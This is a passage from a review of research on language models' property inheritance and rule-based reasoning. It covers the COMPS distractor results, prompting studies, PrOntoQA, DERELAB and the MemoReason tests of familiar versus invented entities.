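This preference was strongest in the larger next-word models. In the GPT-2 family and the family that includes GPT-J, scores with a distractor in between fell as the models grew. GPT-J scored about 24%, 26.2 points below chance, even though this figure counts only items where it had chosen correctly between the two known animals. The masked-word models also did badly with distractors, but the distractor's position made no consistent difference to their scores.

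A score of 24% can't come from guessing. GPT-J was responding systematically to something, probably the order of the sentences. This may be because "therefore" usually introduces a conclusion from the sentence just before it. After "A dax is a penguin. Therefore, a ...", a reader expects to hear about the dax, so almost any property might seem more natural after "dax" than after "wug". If so, the model favored a reasonable continuation of the text over the one that followed from the premises.

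GPT-J's scores on one item, which tested the property of having hooves with a horse and a dog, show the change. Without a distractor, "has hooves" was about 3.5 times as likely when the fep was a horse as when it was a dog. When the sentence about the dog came before the one about the horse, the phrase was about equally likely after either noun. When the sentence about the dog came second, the phrase was 1.7 times as likely after the dog's noun. The horse was called a fep and the dog a wug in both orders, so a bias toward the word "wug" may have contributed, although the benchmark as a whole alternated the nouns. With the second set of nouns, two smaller models related to GPT-J rose to about chance, but GPT-J stayed well below it.

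Much larger models had the same problem. On a sample of 1,200 items per step, all four original GPT-3 models scored below chance with a distractor in between, including the largest, with 175 billion parameters. That model did better than the next largest, so the decline with size did not continue. OpenAI had trained three later versions further on human-written demonstrations, and two of them also on computer code. These three scored about 91% without a distractor, but the extra training did not make them reliably better with one. One of them, text-davinci-002, scored below chance wherever the distractor was.

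A preference for the more recent noun can't explain that last result, because it would raise one of the two scores. The model must have tended to give the property to the noun for the wrong animal in both orders, but the results don't show why.

Misra and colleagues did not test people on these items, and they say it is an open question whether the distractors would affect people. Most readers would surely work out that the wug is the one that can fly. But the test gave the models no opportunity to reason, because it compared the probabilities they assigned to a phrase instead of asking them a question.

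### Right answers without the prior knowledge

If a model uses knowledge that robins can fly to infer that a wug can, it should also prefer "a robin can fly" to "a penguin can fly". Misra and colleagues checked this by looking at items that a model had got wrong when they used known nouns. The models were still right on 41.3% of the matching items with an invented noun. Those right answers can't have come from the property knowledge that the models seemed to use, or at least not from knowledge that the first step had detected.

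About a third of the answers to the known versions were wrong, so these cases make up roughly 14 of the 68.9 percentage points in the average score. About one in five right answers about wugs therefore lacked the expected support.

The paper gives the accuracy after a wrong known version, and the overall averages make it possible to estimate the accuracy after a right one. If *k* is the share of known versions that were right, then

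overall accuracy = *k* × (accuracy after right) + (1 − *k*) × (accuracy after wrong).

With *k* = 0.671, this gives the middle column below. The estimates are approximate because *k* differs between models.

| | Known version right | Known version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented noun | about 82% | 41.3% |
| Earlier distractor | about 61% | 55.6% |
| Distractor in between | about 49% | 42.8% |

The first row gives some evidence of inheritance. A model that guessed would get 50% right in both columns, but these models usually repeated their own mistakes. Inheritance would produce this pattern, since a model that wrongly favours penguins as fliers should conclude that a wug that is a penguin is more likely to fly. However, perfectly consistent inheritance would give 100% and 0%, and the observed 82% and 41% are far from that.

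Some of the inconsistency is probably noise. When a model rates two animals as almost equally likely to have a property, a small change in wording can reverse its choice. The longer sentence may also bring out knowledge that the short one missed. Misra and colleagues take the 41.3% as a sign that the models relied on superficial cues. That figure is a good reason not to treat a single right answer as evidence of inheritance.

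The other two rows are more damaging. Knowing the property raised scores by about 41 points without a distractor, but by only 5 or 6 with one. The models still knew the facts about robins and penguins, but this knowledge had almost stopped influencing which noun they chose. Restricting the test to properties that a model knows therefore does little to improve its scores with distractors.

### Giving models instructions and examples

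Psychologists normally give participants instructions, and often a few practice items, before asking them to complete something like "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. Therefore, a". Lampinen (2022), in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, argues that language models must likewise be "guided into an experiment-appropriate behavioral context". They have learned to imitate text by many people with different beliefs and purposes, and a short prompt gives them little indication that they should continue it with a correct inference.

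Misra and colleagues accepted this criticism but pointed out that examples can introduce new shortcuts. If the first noun is the right one in every example, a model can learn to favour the first noun and ignore the animals.

A follow-up study, *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* (Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald, 2024), tested both possibilities on the distractor items. The researchers gave 12 open next-word models up to six worked examples, with or without instructions. The models had between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters and included versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. In one set of instructions, aliens had arrived with their own words for Earth's animals and needed help learning about them.

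The examples and the test items shared no animals, properties or invented nouns, so the examples could not reveal an answer. To detect whether models were choosing a noun by its position, the researchers made some example sets in which the first noun was always right and others in which the second was. They then tested the models on items that fitted the pattern and items that broke it. A model that copied the position would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, while a model that used the animals would do well on both.

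Without examples, the models averaged about 50%, with or without instructions. With both instructions and examples, their scores rose steadily with the number of examples, until they were about as accurate on the invented nouns as on the known animals. Lampinen's objection was therefore largely right about this format, because the 50% scores greatly understated what the models could do with a little help. The improvement may look slightly larger than it was, because the reported scores use whichever instructions worked best for each model.

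The researchers then turned the same items into questions. After reading that a gek is a beaver and a wif is a gorilla, the model had to say which one has a flat tail. The questions should be no harder for a model that understood the premises. But the answer is now one of the two nouns, so a habit of choosing the first or second noun can directly determine the model's answer.

Many of the models relied on where the answer had appeared in the examples. GPT-2 XL, OPT-6.7B, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B did much better on test items that fitted the pattern in the examples than on items that broke it, where they sometimes scored below chance. Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B showed some sign of the same effect but generally stayed well above chance. A person who had just seen six examples with the answer in the same place might also start to expect it there, but would presumably still notice that gorillas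 don't have flat tails.

The four models with additional training to follow instructions were more reliable, scoring above chance in both formats. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) likewise found that models without such training were worse at property inheritance. But the instruction-trained OLMo 7B favoured the first noun in the question format, even after six examples in which the second was right. GPT-J had the opposite bias, so not all models prefer the most recent noun.

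Misra and colleagues conclude that experimental context can produce property inheritance, but inconsistently. Results from the models without instruction training support this, since these models could make the inference in one question format but often failed in another that required the same knowledge.

### Whether the distractor effect persists

Researchers still use COMPS, but mostly with small models, and they often report a single score. Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* that the COMPS accuracy of Pythia-12b, an open model from 2023, levelled off early in training. COMPS is also part of the 2026 BabyLM challenge, which has one track limited to 10 million words of training text. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a single COMPS metric in the challenge that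 covers properties, inheritance and interference from distractors. A model can raise this score without getting better at handling distractors.

This happened in *Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026), the most recent study to break down the results. The study trained small masked-word models on about 10 million words. In some models, the vectors for words such as "banana" were initially set using pictures of the things they name instead of random numbers. The table shows the average change in accuracy across nine pairs of models with and without these picture-based starting vectors.

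| COMPS items | Change in points | Pairs that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | +1.37 | 9 of 9 |
| Invented noun | +3.65 | 9 of 9 |
| Earlier distractor | +0.15 | 4 of 9 |
| Distractor in between | +0.04 | 4 of 9 |

The models had learned more about the properties of things and could apply some of that knowledge to a wug, but this did not help when a dax was added as a distractor. Bylinina suggests that superficial cues dominate the distractor items. The result also fits the estimates for the 22 older models, whose property knowledge made little difference when there was a distractor. In both cases, the models seem to have trouble keeping track of which noun belongs to which animal. The models in this study are tiny, though, and it reports only changes in accuracy.

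No one seems to have published separate distractor scores for any of the leading models of 2026, but studies with other kinds of distractor give some idea of what to expect. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four standard benchmarks. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of them, but its accuracy on individual questions was less stable. On a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by an average of about 12 points for the worst-affected tenth, while other questions became easier.

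But the dax, unlike meaningless words, suggests a wrong answer to the model. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compared unrelated text with text that resembled the question but didn't help answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score over 11 tests fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with unrelated documents and to 48.0 with the lookalike text. The lookalike text cut accuracy from 84% to 33% on questions that required combining several documents, but only from 88% to 83% on competition mathematics.

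A COMPS distractor is one short sentence about a lookalike. The researchers usually chose the distracting noun for its similarity to the correct one, as with the penguin and the robin. Instruction-trained models from 2024 with at most 9 billion parameters already beat chance on such items, so the best public models of December 2026 would probably do well on them if asked directly. Their raw probabilities might still favour the wrong noun, but outsiders can't check this for most commercial models.

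## Stating the principle to separate not knowing it from not applying it

A model that gets a RICA probe wrong may not know the principle, or may know it but fail to apply it. RICA's results don't show which, because its probes never state the principle. Other tests state the principle and either leave out a different piece of the inference or state every piece.

The table shows one inference in three forms. The question is always which of two objects is more likely to fit into the other.

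| Form | What the text states | What the model must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Principle unstated | A prindag is smaller than a fluberg. | The rule that smaller things are more likely to fit into larger ones than the other way round |
| Fact unstated | Smaller things are more likely to fit into larger ones than the other way round. | The fact that a thimble is smaller than an elephant |
| Everything stated | The rule, and the fact that a prindag is smaller than a fluberg | Only the conclusion |

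RICA uses the first form, Leap-of-Thought (2020) the second, and RuleTaker (2020), PrOntoQA (2022) and DERELAB (2026) the third. COMPS is closest to the first, since it gives the premise that a wug is a robin and the model must supply the fact that robins fly. The second form needs familiar nouns, because a model has no information about the size of a prindag unless the text provides it.

### Locating a failure

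A tester can give a model the first and third forms and also ask it directly whether smaller things are more likely to fit into larger ones. The combination of answers suggests whether the model doesn't know the principle or doesn't apply it.

| Accepts the principle when asked | Right when it is unstated | Right when it is stated | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | The model doesn't know the principle |
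| Yes | No | Yes | The model knows the principle but doesn't bring it to bear |
| Yes | No | No | The model can't carry out the step, or misreads the sentence |
| No | Yes | Yes | The direct question is a poor test, or the model used a shortcut |

The stated principle contains the words "more likely to fit", so a model could copy "more" from it without reasoning. To check for this, the tester can state a false version, that smaller things are *less* likely to fit into larger ones, and see whether the answer reverses.

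### Leaving out the category

One Leap-Of-Thought item says that mammals have belly buttons and fish don't, then asks whether a whale has one. The model has to supply the fact that whales are mammals. *Leap-Of-Thought* (Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues, 2020) trained RoBERTa-large on about 31,000 such items and tested it on 1,289 items about different things. The model scored 65.2% without the relevant rule, 88.8% with the rule, and 99.7% when the text also stated the category.

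RoBERTa-large could therefore combine the pieces almost perfectly when it had them all, and most of its errors in the middle condition came from the missing category. To confirm this, the researchers asked the model about each category separately and sorted the items by its answers. They made a second set of items with invented properties, such as "If something often has part wing, then it is a group-1". The model can't have learned whether a toucan is a group-1, so it can't recall the conclusion.

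| Model's beliefs about the missing facts | Real properties | Invented properties |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 99.7% | 95.0% |
| Some wrong | 70.0% | 66.3% |
| All wrong | 13.0% | 7.1% |
| All items | 88.8% | 76.9% |
| All items, after the text corrected the wrong beliefs | 98.3% | 94.1% |

The low scores in the third row are good evidence that the model was using its beliefs, because it repeated its own mistakes much more consistently than the COMPS models did. But the COMPS models had no training for the task. The 13.0% is also based on few items. If each item depends on two beliefs, the published figures imply that both were wrong on only about 3% of items, or around 40.

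Talmor and colleagues used invented nouns only as a control. They replaced "whale" with strings such as "foltopia", whose category no model could know, and RoBERTa-large scored 55.6%. The model could therefore infer only a few of the answers from the rest of the text.

RoBERTa-large, one of the models that failed RICA's handwritten statements even with more training examples, learned to combine stated rules and facts almost perfectly on Leap-of-Thought. This suggests that it didn't fail on RICA because of a general inability to combine two sentences. The comparison is loose, though, because Leap-of-Thought's test items follow the same templates as its training items, unlike RICA's handwritten statements.

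### Stating everything

RuleTaker, a dataset by Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, tests whether a model can tell if a claim follows from a set of facts and rules written in English. Talmor and colleagues trained RoBERTa on RuleTaker and on everyday questions such as "Does an aircraft fly?", but not on any Leap-of-Thought items. The model then scored 98.4% on Leap-of-Thought when everything was stated and 79.1% when the category was left out. Training it separately to follow rules and to recall facts had taught it to do both at once, though less reliably than training on Leap-of-Thought itself did.

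Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, introduced PrOntoQA, which generates chains of categories. A typical item says that Fae is a cat, that each cat is a carnivore and that every carnivore is not herbivorous, and then asks whether it is true that Fae is not herbivorous. PrOntoQA can produce the same kind of problem with three category systems:

- *True* systems use real categories that match the world.
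- *False* systems use real names in a random arrangement, so an item may say that all mammals are cats.
- *Invented* systems use words such as "wumpus".

Comparing true systems with invented ones shows how much prior knowledge helps when it agrees with the text, and comparing false systems with invented ones shows how much it interferes when it disagrees.

Saparov and He tested models from the GPT-3 family in September 2022, with eight worked examples in each prompt and 400 problems per condition. Only the strongest, text-davinci-002, did better than chance. It did much better with true systems than with invented ones, so prior knowledge helped it a lot when that knowledge was right. It did only slightly worse with false systems than with invented ones, so wrong prior knowledge did little harm.

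Proofs had one, three or five steps. On five-step problems that listed the rules in reverse order of use, accuracy fell to chance. With true categories, however, accuracy didn't drop between three and five steps. The model could skip steps because it already knew, for example, that cats are animals. A high score with true categories is therefore poor evidence that a model followed the stated rules.

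In the written proofs for five-step problems with invented names, 93.2% of individual steps followed validly from the text. The first mistake was usually a valid but useless step, such as deriving that Fae is a mammal when the question was whether Fae is herbivorous. The model often failed to return to the correct proof path afterwards. It could apply a rule but had trouble choosing which one to apply, a difficulty that a two-sentence probe about prindags wouldn't reveal.

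Newer models do much better. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, ran the false-category version with distractors and one to three steps. GPT-4, from 2023, scored between 75% and 98.7% depending on the prompt. In June 2025, o3 scored between 90.7% and 100%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro between 98.7% and 100%. They didn't test true or invented categories, but true categories could raise Gemini's scores by at most 1.3 percentage points on problems this short.

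Longer problems were still difficult for models in 2025. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) found that reasoning models handled simple proof problems well but failed abruptly as the problems became more complex.

### Real words in impossible arrangements

Like RICA, ACCORD leaves the principle unstated, but it gives the model statements that contradict the real world. In one item, outer space is part of a watch and the watch is near the planet. The model has to supply the rule that a part is near whatever the whole is near and conclude that outer space is near the planet.

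*ACCORD* (Roewer-Després, Feng and colleagues, 2024) adds such statements to 74 questions from CommonsenseQA. The question for this item asks where someone leaving the planet first ends up. In one version, the statements support the ordinary answer, "outer space". In the other, the statements are that paying debts is part of a forest and that the forest is near the planet, which makes "pay debts" the intended answer. The two versions are equally absurd, need the same rule and have the same number of steps, so the gap between their scores measures how much the real-world answer influences the model. The fall in both scores as steps are added measures the difficulty of the reasoning.

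GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, all from 2024, did significantly better when the statements supported the ordinary answer than when they supported another one. Scores in both cases fell quickly as the number of steps rose. When the statements supported another answer, scores soon dropped below chance, presumably because the models gave the ordinary answer instead. Distractors made little difference when the number of steps was the same.

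Some of these failures may be reasonable. "Pay debts" isn't a place, and being near the planet doesn't make something the first stop after leaving it, so a sensible reader might ignore the statements and choose "outer space". Roewer-Després and colleagues didn't test people, but they expect that crowd workers would do badly. The results are also weak evidence about current models, because the 2025 scores on PrOntoQA's false categories suggest that models have become better at setting real-world knowledge aside, at least when the text states the rules.

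### Rules with exceptions

PrOntoQA's rules have no exceptions, whereas most commonsense principles do. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, August 2026) states rules that hold "generally" and then adds information that may cancel a conclusion.

For example, the text might say that tools are generally made of titanium and that the zibber is a tool. The model should answer "yes" when asked whether the zibber is made of titanium. The answer should change to "no" if the next message says that the zibber is an exception to the rule, but stay "yes" if the message says only that the zibber is red. Some conversations also include two experts who disagree, one more reliable than the other.

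The test has 900 conversations with 18,390 question turns. A third of the conversations involve default reasoning, which uses chains of general rules like the one about tools. The rest involve inheritance, in which a property passes down a hierarchy of categories unless something blocks it. After each update, the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown". In default reasoning, it also says whether the update strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect.

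A program generates the names from letter patterns and filters out real English words. One of the published examples, "Atool", is the name of a kind of tool, so it gives away the category. That would be a serious flaw in a test that withheld the category, but it matters little here because the text states it.

No human labels are involved. An algorithm based on a 1990 theory of inheritance works out each answer from the information given so far:

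- A statement about the entity itself overrides anything inherited.
- A more specific category overrides a more general one.
- If two sources conflict and neither is more specific, the answer is "unknown".

Sadhu and colleagues then looked at turns where a model had just answered "yes". They compared its accuracy when new evidence confirmed that answer with its accuracy when new evidence should have overturned it. These are some of the results for default reasoning:

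| Model | Right after confirming evidence | Right after overturning evidence | Labelled overturning evidence as weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 88.1% | 87.3% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 97.0% |

GPT-5.1 came close to always repeating "yes", which would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias. All the models are weaker than the best public ones of December 2026. The prompt told them to output only the answer word, and GPT-5.1 ran without extended reasoning.

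Extended thinking cut Qwen3-32B's gap between the first two columns from 0.67 to 0.01, although it also made the model less accurate after confirming evidence. But GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering and still had a gap of 0.67, while Gemma 4 31B did well without extended thinking.

Because the text states every rule, missing knowledge can't explain these errors. GPT-5-mini's results look like a clear case of a model that understands the new evidence but doesn't act on it, though there are two reasons for caution.

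"Unknown" can count as a wrong answer even when it is sensible. Suppose that the zibber is a tool, that tools are generally made of titanium, and that titanium things are generally shiny. Learning that the zibber isn't made of titanium removes the reason to think it is shiny, but doesn't show that it is dull. "Unknown" would then be a sensible answer, but Sadhu and colleagues say the model should change its answer from "yes" to "no". They ask the model whether the information *supports* the conclusion, so "no" is defensible but easy to misread.

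GPT-5-mini may have been answering "unknown". Sadhu and colleagues describe such models as still answering "yes", but the score doesn't separate the two answers. When the correct answer after a series of updates differed from the initial one, GPT-5-mini wrongly kept its first answer only 2% of the time. On inheritance, it was right after 99.7% of the updates that overturned an earlier conclusion. It therefore doesn't seem to refuse to change its answers in general.

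The other reason is that the yes/no question came before the question about the update's effect. Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order for six models, excluding both GPT models. Gemma 4 31B then labelled 26.4% of overturning updates as weakening, down from 97.0%, and Qwen3-32B without thinking fell from 80.3% to 41.4%. The high figures had depended partly on answering the yes/no question first. The bias remained. Five of the six gaps grew, and the sixth barely changed.

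To check whether the invented names caused the errors, Sadhu and colleagues also tested seven models with real names, such as "mandolin", in their place. Scores on default reasoning and simple hierarchies changed little and in no consistent direction. On branching hierarchies, all seven models did better with real names, by 2 to 24 percentage points. The invented names therefore don't explain the default-reasoning results in the table, but they may have made the branching hierarchies harder.

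### Following a rule without knowing it

A model can get a perfect score on a stated-rule test without any common sense. If the stated rule is that smaller things never fit into larger ones, a model that follows it will conclude that a prindag can't fit into a larger fluberg, and this counts as correct even though the rule is absurd. PrOntoQA's false categories also require following false rules, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's near-perfect score on them isn't evidence that it believes all mammals are cats. Likewise, a perfect score with true rules isn't evidence that a model knew those rules beforehand.

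In an even clearer example, McGinness and Baumgartner had three small language models translate PrOntoQA problems into formal logic and passed the results to Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements is consistent. This combination scored between 98.3% and 100%, and Z3 usually needed less than a hundredth of a second per problem. Z3 has no information about cats or mammals. The language models had to interpret the English sentences, but the translation didn't depend on whether the sentences were true.

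Models can also learn to follow rules from material that contains no facts about the world. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on chains of rules about invented attributes such as "zorbi". The model had to name the next step of a proof without writing out any reasoning. After training on gradually harder problems, it reached 98% accuracy on proofs that required looking up to 256 steps ahead. The training improved the model's ability to use rules without teaching it anything about size, weight or floating, and they found that the skill carried over to reasoning problems in ordinary language.

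Commonsense reasoning also involves finding the relevant rule and noticing when it doesn't apply. DERELAB states its exceptions, but nobody tells a person that a steel bolt is an exception to the rule that lighter things float better. Recognizing that exception requires some knowledge of steel.

Failing a stated-rule test doesn't show a lack of common sense, because someone who knows a great deal about cats could still lose track of a five-step proof about wumpuses.

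## Comparing the same problem with familiar and invented entities

If a model gets 60% of probes about prindags and flubergs right, we can't tell from the score alone whether it made errors because the entities were unfamiliar or because the reasoning is hard for it with any entities. Similarly, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthWorlds* that a high score shows that a model can manage without stored facts, but not how much it normally relies on them.

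A tester can find out more by also giving the model a familiar counterpart of each problem, which is the same problem with real entities. The familiarity gap is the difference between the two scores:

familiarity gap = accuracy with familiar entities − accuracy with novel entities.

### Why both versions need the same structure

The gap is informative only if the two versions differ only in their entities. In *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared two sets of questions that differed in other ways too. They took 900 questions about real subjects from three existing datasets, then wrote 900 new ones about 300 different Wikipedia passages in which a language model had replaced the names and other key details.

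GPT-4 gave exactly the right answer to 69.9% of the questions from HotpotQA, an existing dataset, but to only 53.1% of the new two-step questions on invented passages. Tighidet and colleagues object that the change of questions could explain the whole 16.8-point gap. CofCA's own figures support this objection, because they show that changing the dataset can move a score by almost as much even when the subjects are real. GPT-4 scored 12.6 points lower on MuSiQue, another existing dataset about real subjects, than on HotpotQA.

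Wu and colleagues also ran a closer comparison by rewriting 300 passages from HotpotQA itself. GPT-4's score fell from 71.4% to 63.5%, a drop less than half the size of the original gap. They matched the number of reasoning steps, but it isn't clear that they kept the same questions, so even this smaller gap may partly reflect a difference in difficulty.

Gu and colleagues avoid the problem by generating two sets of documents from the same network of facts. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. They first test models without the documents. Scores on the invented world should be close to zero, because no model can know where Caleb Ardent studied. The gap between scores on the real and invented worlds therefore measures recall directly. Giving the models the documents improved their scores in both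 worlds but did not eliminate the gap.

### How MemoReason builds its pairs

MemoReason (September 2026), by Tighidet and colleagues, applies the same idea to 100 real documents, mostly the introductions of Wikipedia articles. The researchers turned each document into a template by marking the names, dates and numbers that could change. They filled each template with ten sets of invented values.

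Random values would often produce nonsense, so the researchers wrote rules for each document. If a text mentions fourteen casualties, of whom nine are injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. Events stay in the same order, and each number stays within a range around the original, which prevents impossible values such as a lifespan of 800 years. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the templates and questions, and 15 people checked them, changing almost half of the questions and answers.

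Each document has 12 questions, which combine four kinds of question with three kinds of answer. The questions involve looking up a fact, arithmetic, reasoning about time, or some other inference. The answer changes with the replacements, stays the same, or isn't in the document, in which case the model should decline to answer. This gives 1,200 questions about real documents and 12,000 about invented ones.

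For example, one question asks how many years passed between the liberation of Velanthor in 1938 and the formation of the Sovereign Pact Stability Council in 1949. The original document is evidently about France, which was liberated in 1944 and began its Fifth Republic in 1958, so the right answer is 14 for the real document and 11 for the invented one. New names don't always disguise a document, however. A well-read person could still guess the country here, because the text describes a short-lived regime that fell during a conflict and a semi-presidential system that replaced it.

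### Measuring the difference

For each question *i*, let *Fᵢ* be 1 if the model answers the real version correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Let *Nᵢ* be the share of the ten invented versions that it answers correctly. The paired difference is

Δᵢ = *Nᵢ* − *Fᵢ*.

If a model answers the real version of a question and eight of its ten invented versions correctly, the paired difference for that question is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The average of these differences over all questions is the negative of the familiarity gap. Apart from the effect of the entities, a question is equally hard in both versions, so its difficulty largely cancels out in the subtraction.

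Tighidet and colleagues used each document with 12 questions and ten sets of replacements, so they estimated the uncertainty by document. They repeatedly drew 100 whole documents at random, allowing the same document to be drawn more than once, and recalculated the results each time.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.67% on the real documents and 92.30% on the invented ones, so its familiarity gap is 3.37 points. This may seem small, but the model made few errors to begin with. The error ratio compares the two error rates:

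(100 − 92.30) / (100 − 95.67) = 7.70 / 4.33 ≈ 1.78.

Replacing the entities therefore increased its errors by 78%. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of only 1.37 points and an error ratio of 1.06, but it got more than a fifth of the questions wrong in either version. A small gap may just mean that a model does poorly on both versions. The error ratio, however, becomes unstable when errors are rare. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 4.33%, for example, amounts to 52 questions.

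Some answers also change from wrong to right when invented entities replace real ones, which the accuracy gap alone doesn't show. Tighidet and colleagues report that 5.51% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right answers on real documents became wrong after replacement, while 2.07% of its right answers on invented documents were wrong on the real versions. Out of every 100 pairs, about 5.3 answers went from right to wrong and about 1.9 went from wrong to right.

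### Results for nine models

The table shows accuracy on all questions, followed by two results for the reasoning questions whose answers change.

| Model | Real | Invented | Error ratio | Drop on reasoning questions (points) | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 1.78 | 7.8 | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 1.53 | 8.0 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 1.36 | 6.6 | 1.2% |
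| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.8% | 87.7% | 1.34 | 7.0 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 89.1% | 86.3% | 1.25 | 6.5 | 2.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 1.11 | 6.5 | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 1.06 | 6.6 | 3.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 1.28 | 8.1 | 1.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.3% | 66.4% | 1.09 | 7.8 | 2.5% |

All nine drops on reasoning questions are statistically significant, and they are surprisingly similar in size, given how much the models differ in ability. The overall gaps are smaller because reasoning questions make up only a quarter of the benchmark, but these questions account for more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall gap.

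Every model lost fewer points on arithmetic (1.4 to 7.2) than on inferences that involved neither arithmetic nor time (7.4 to 15.7). Tighidet and colleagues suggest that arithmetic questions follow a few patterns that are common in training data, whereas other inferences vary much more.

### Why a familiarity gap is not proof of recall

Familiar names could raise a model's score by helping it recall the answer or use the document more reliably. To look for recall, Tighidet and colleagues calculated a shortcut rate, which measures how often a wrong answer about an invented document is the right answer for the real one. An answer of 14 years for Velanthor would be an example.

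The shortcut rates on reasoning questions ranged from 1.0% to 3.2%. They are often lower than the share of wrong answers that repeat the real answer, because each rate is averaged over questions and a question that a model never gets wrong counts as zero. Tighidet and colleagues describe this averaging for a follow-up experiment, and the main figures are consistent with it.

The published numbers still give an upper limit for the share of wrong answers that repeated the real answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of 2.01% over 300 questions amounts to about six questions' worth of repeated answers. Each question has ten invented versions, so between 6 and 60 of the model's 325 wrong answers were repeats, or 2% to 19%. The maximum is lower for every other model, so at least four in five of each model's errors were not the real answer.

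A low shortcut rate doesn't rule out recall on the real documents, however. The name "Velanthor" is unlikely to prompt a model to retrieve a fact about France, so recall could help with the real version without causing any errors in the invented one. Tighidet and colleagues therefore ran a better test with four of the models, keeping the real names and changing only the numbers and dates. A model that relied on recall should often give the old answer. Each model's shortcut rate rose by less than one percentage point, to between 2.0% and 3.2%. These models evidently don't often repeat a stored answer when the text contradicts it, but it is harder to establish what they do when memory and text agree, as in the original documents.

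Some of the gap may have little to do with reasoning. Lookup questions only require the model to find a fact in the text, yet on those whose answers change, GPT-OSS 20B lost 7.0 points, the same as on reasoning questions. GPT-OSS 120B lost 7.8 points on lookup and 8.0 on reasoning. These models may have had trouble finding or reproducing unfamiliar names. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 3.1 points on lookup, so such trouble would explain less of its gap.

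Scores dropped much less on questions whose answers stay the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 1.7 points on reasoning questions of this type, and only three of the nine models had a significant drop. If unfamiliar names made the documents harder to follow, scores on these questions should have dropped more. One possible reason for the difference is that some answer formulas work for the real values but not for all the replacements. This fault would lower every model's score, but only on invented versions with new answers. An audit found 15 faulty questions, about 1.4% of the set at the time, and the researchers corrected them. They could look for others by checking which questions all nine models get right in the real version and wrong in the invented ones.

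Tighidet and colleagues also tested whether the gap was larger for documents whose names appear more often in training data. For OLMo 3 7B Think, whose training data is public, they found no clear relationship (*r* = −0.10, 95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.03). Average name frequency is a crude measure of what a model knows about a document, so this is only weak evidence against an effect of familiarity.

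### Partial replacement and extra reasoning

Accuracy fell at first as the researchers replaced more of the familiar entities with invented ones, but in six of the seven models tested it was lowest with 50% to 80% replaced and then recovered slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 91.88% with 80% replaced and 92.30% with all of them replaced. The recovery suggests that unfamiliar names were not the only problem, because their effect alone should have made accuracy fall steadily.

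A partly changed document may be harder because it conflicts with facts the model learned in training, such as by giving a real country an invented founding date. A fully invented document contains fewer such conflicts. But the recoveries were only 0.42 to 0.87 points, and Tighidet and colleagues did not show that they were statistically significant. The seventh model, OLMo 3 7B Instruct, levelled off without a real recovery.

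Raising GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning effort did not reduce the gap between real and invented documents. The main experiment used the lowest effort setting. Medium effort raised accuracy from 90.75% to 94.25% on real documents and from 87.65% to 89.90% on invented ones, so the gap grew from 3.10 to 4.35 points and the error ratio from 1.34 to 1.76. High effort lowered both scores slightly and left the gap at 4.36 points. The changes in the gap were not statistically significant, so they are weak evidence that extra effort widens it.

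Tighidet and colleagues also compared OLMo 3 7B Think, which reasons before it answers, with the Instruct version, which doesn't. On reasoning questions, Think scored 15.0 points higher than Instruct with real documents and 12.6 points higher with invented ones, so its gap between real and invented documents was 2.4 points larger. This difference comes from the questions the document can't answer, where Think did 5.5 points worse with invented entities than with real ones and Instruct did 4.2 points better. On questions with changed answers, the two models' scores dropped by almost the same amount (8.1 and 7.8 points), and on questions with unchanged answers, Think's dropped less. Reasoning before answering therefore doesn't seem to have made the model more dependent on familiar facts when the document contained the answer.

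MemoReason tests reading and inference over documents that supply the relevant facts. Unlike RICA, it doesn't test whether a model can supply an unstated principle about size or weight, so its performance gaps don't measure how much the word "prindag" lowers a model's performance.

### Connecting words with real and invented nouns

WUGNECTIVES (2025), by Brubaker and colleagues, is closer to a commonsense probe because each item is a single sentence whose implications the model has to work out. It combines 740 sentences about invented things with 12 ways of asking about each, giving 8,880 items.

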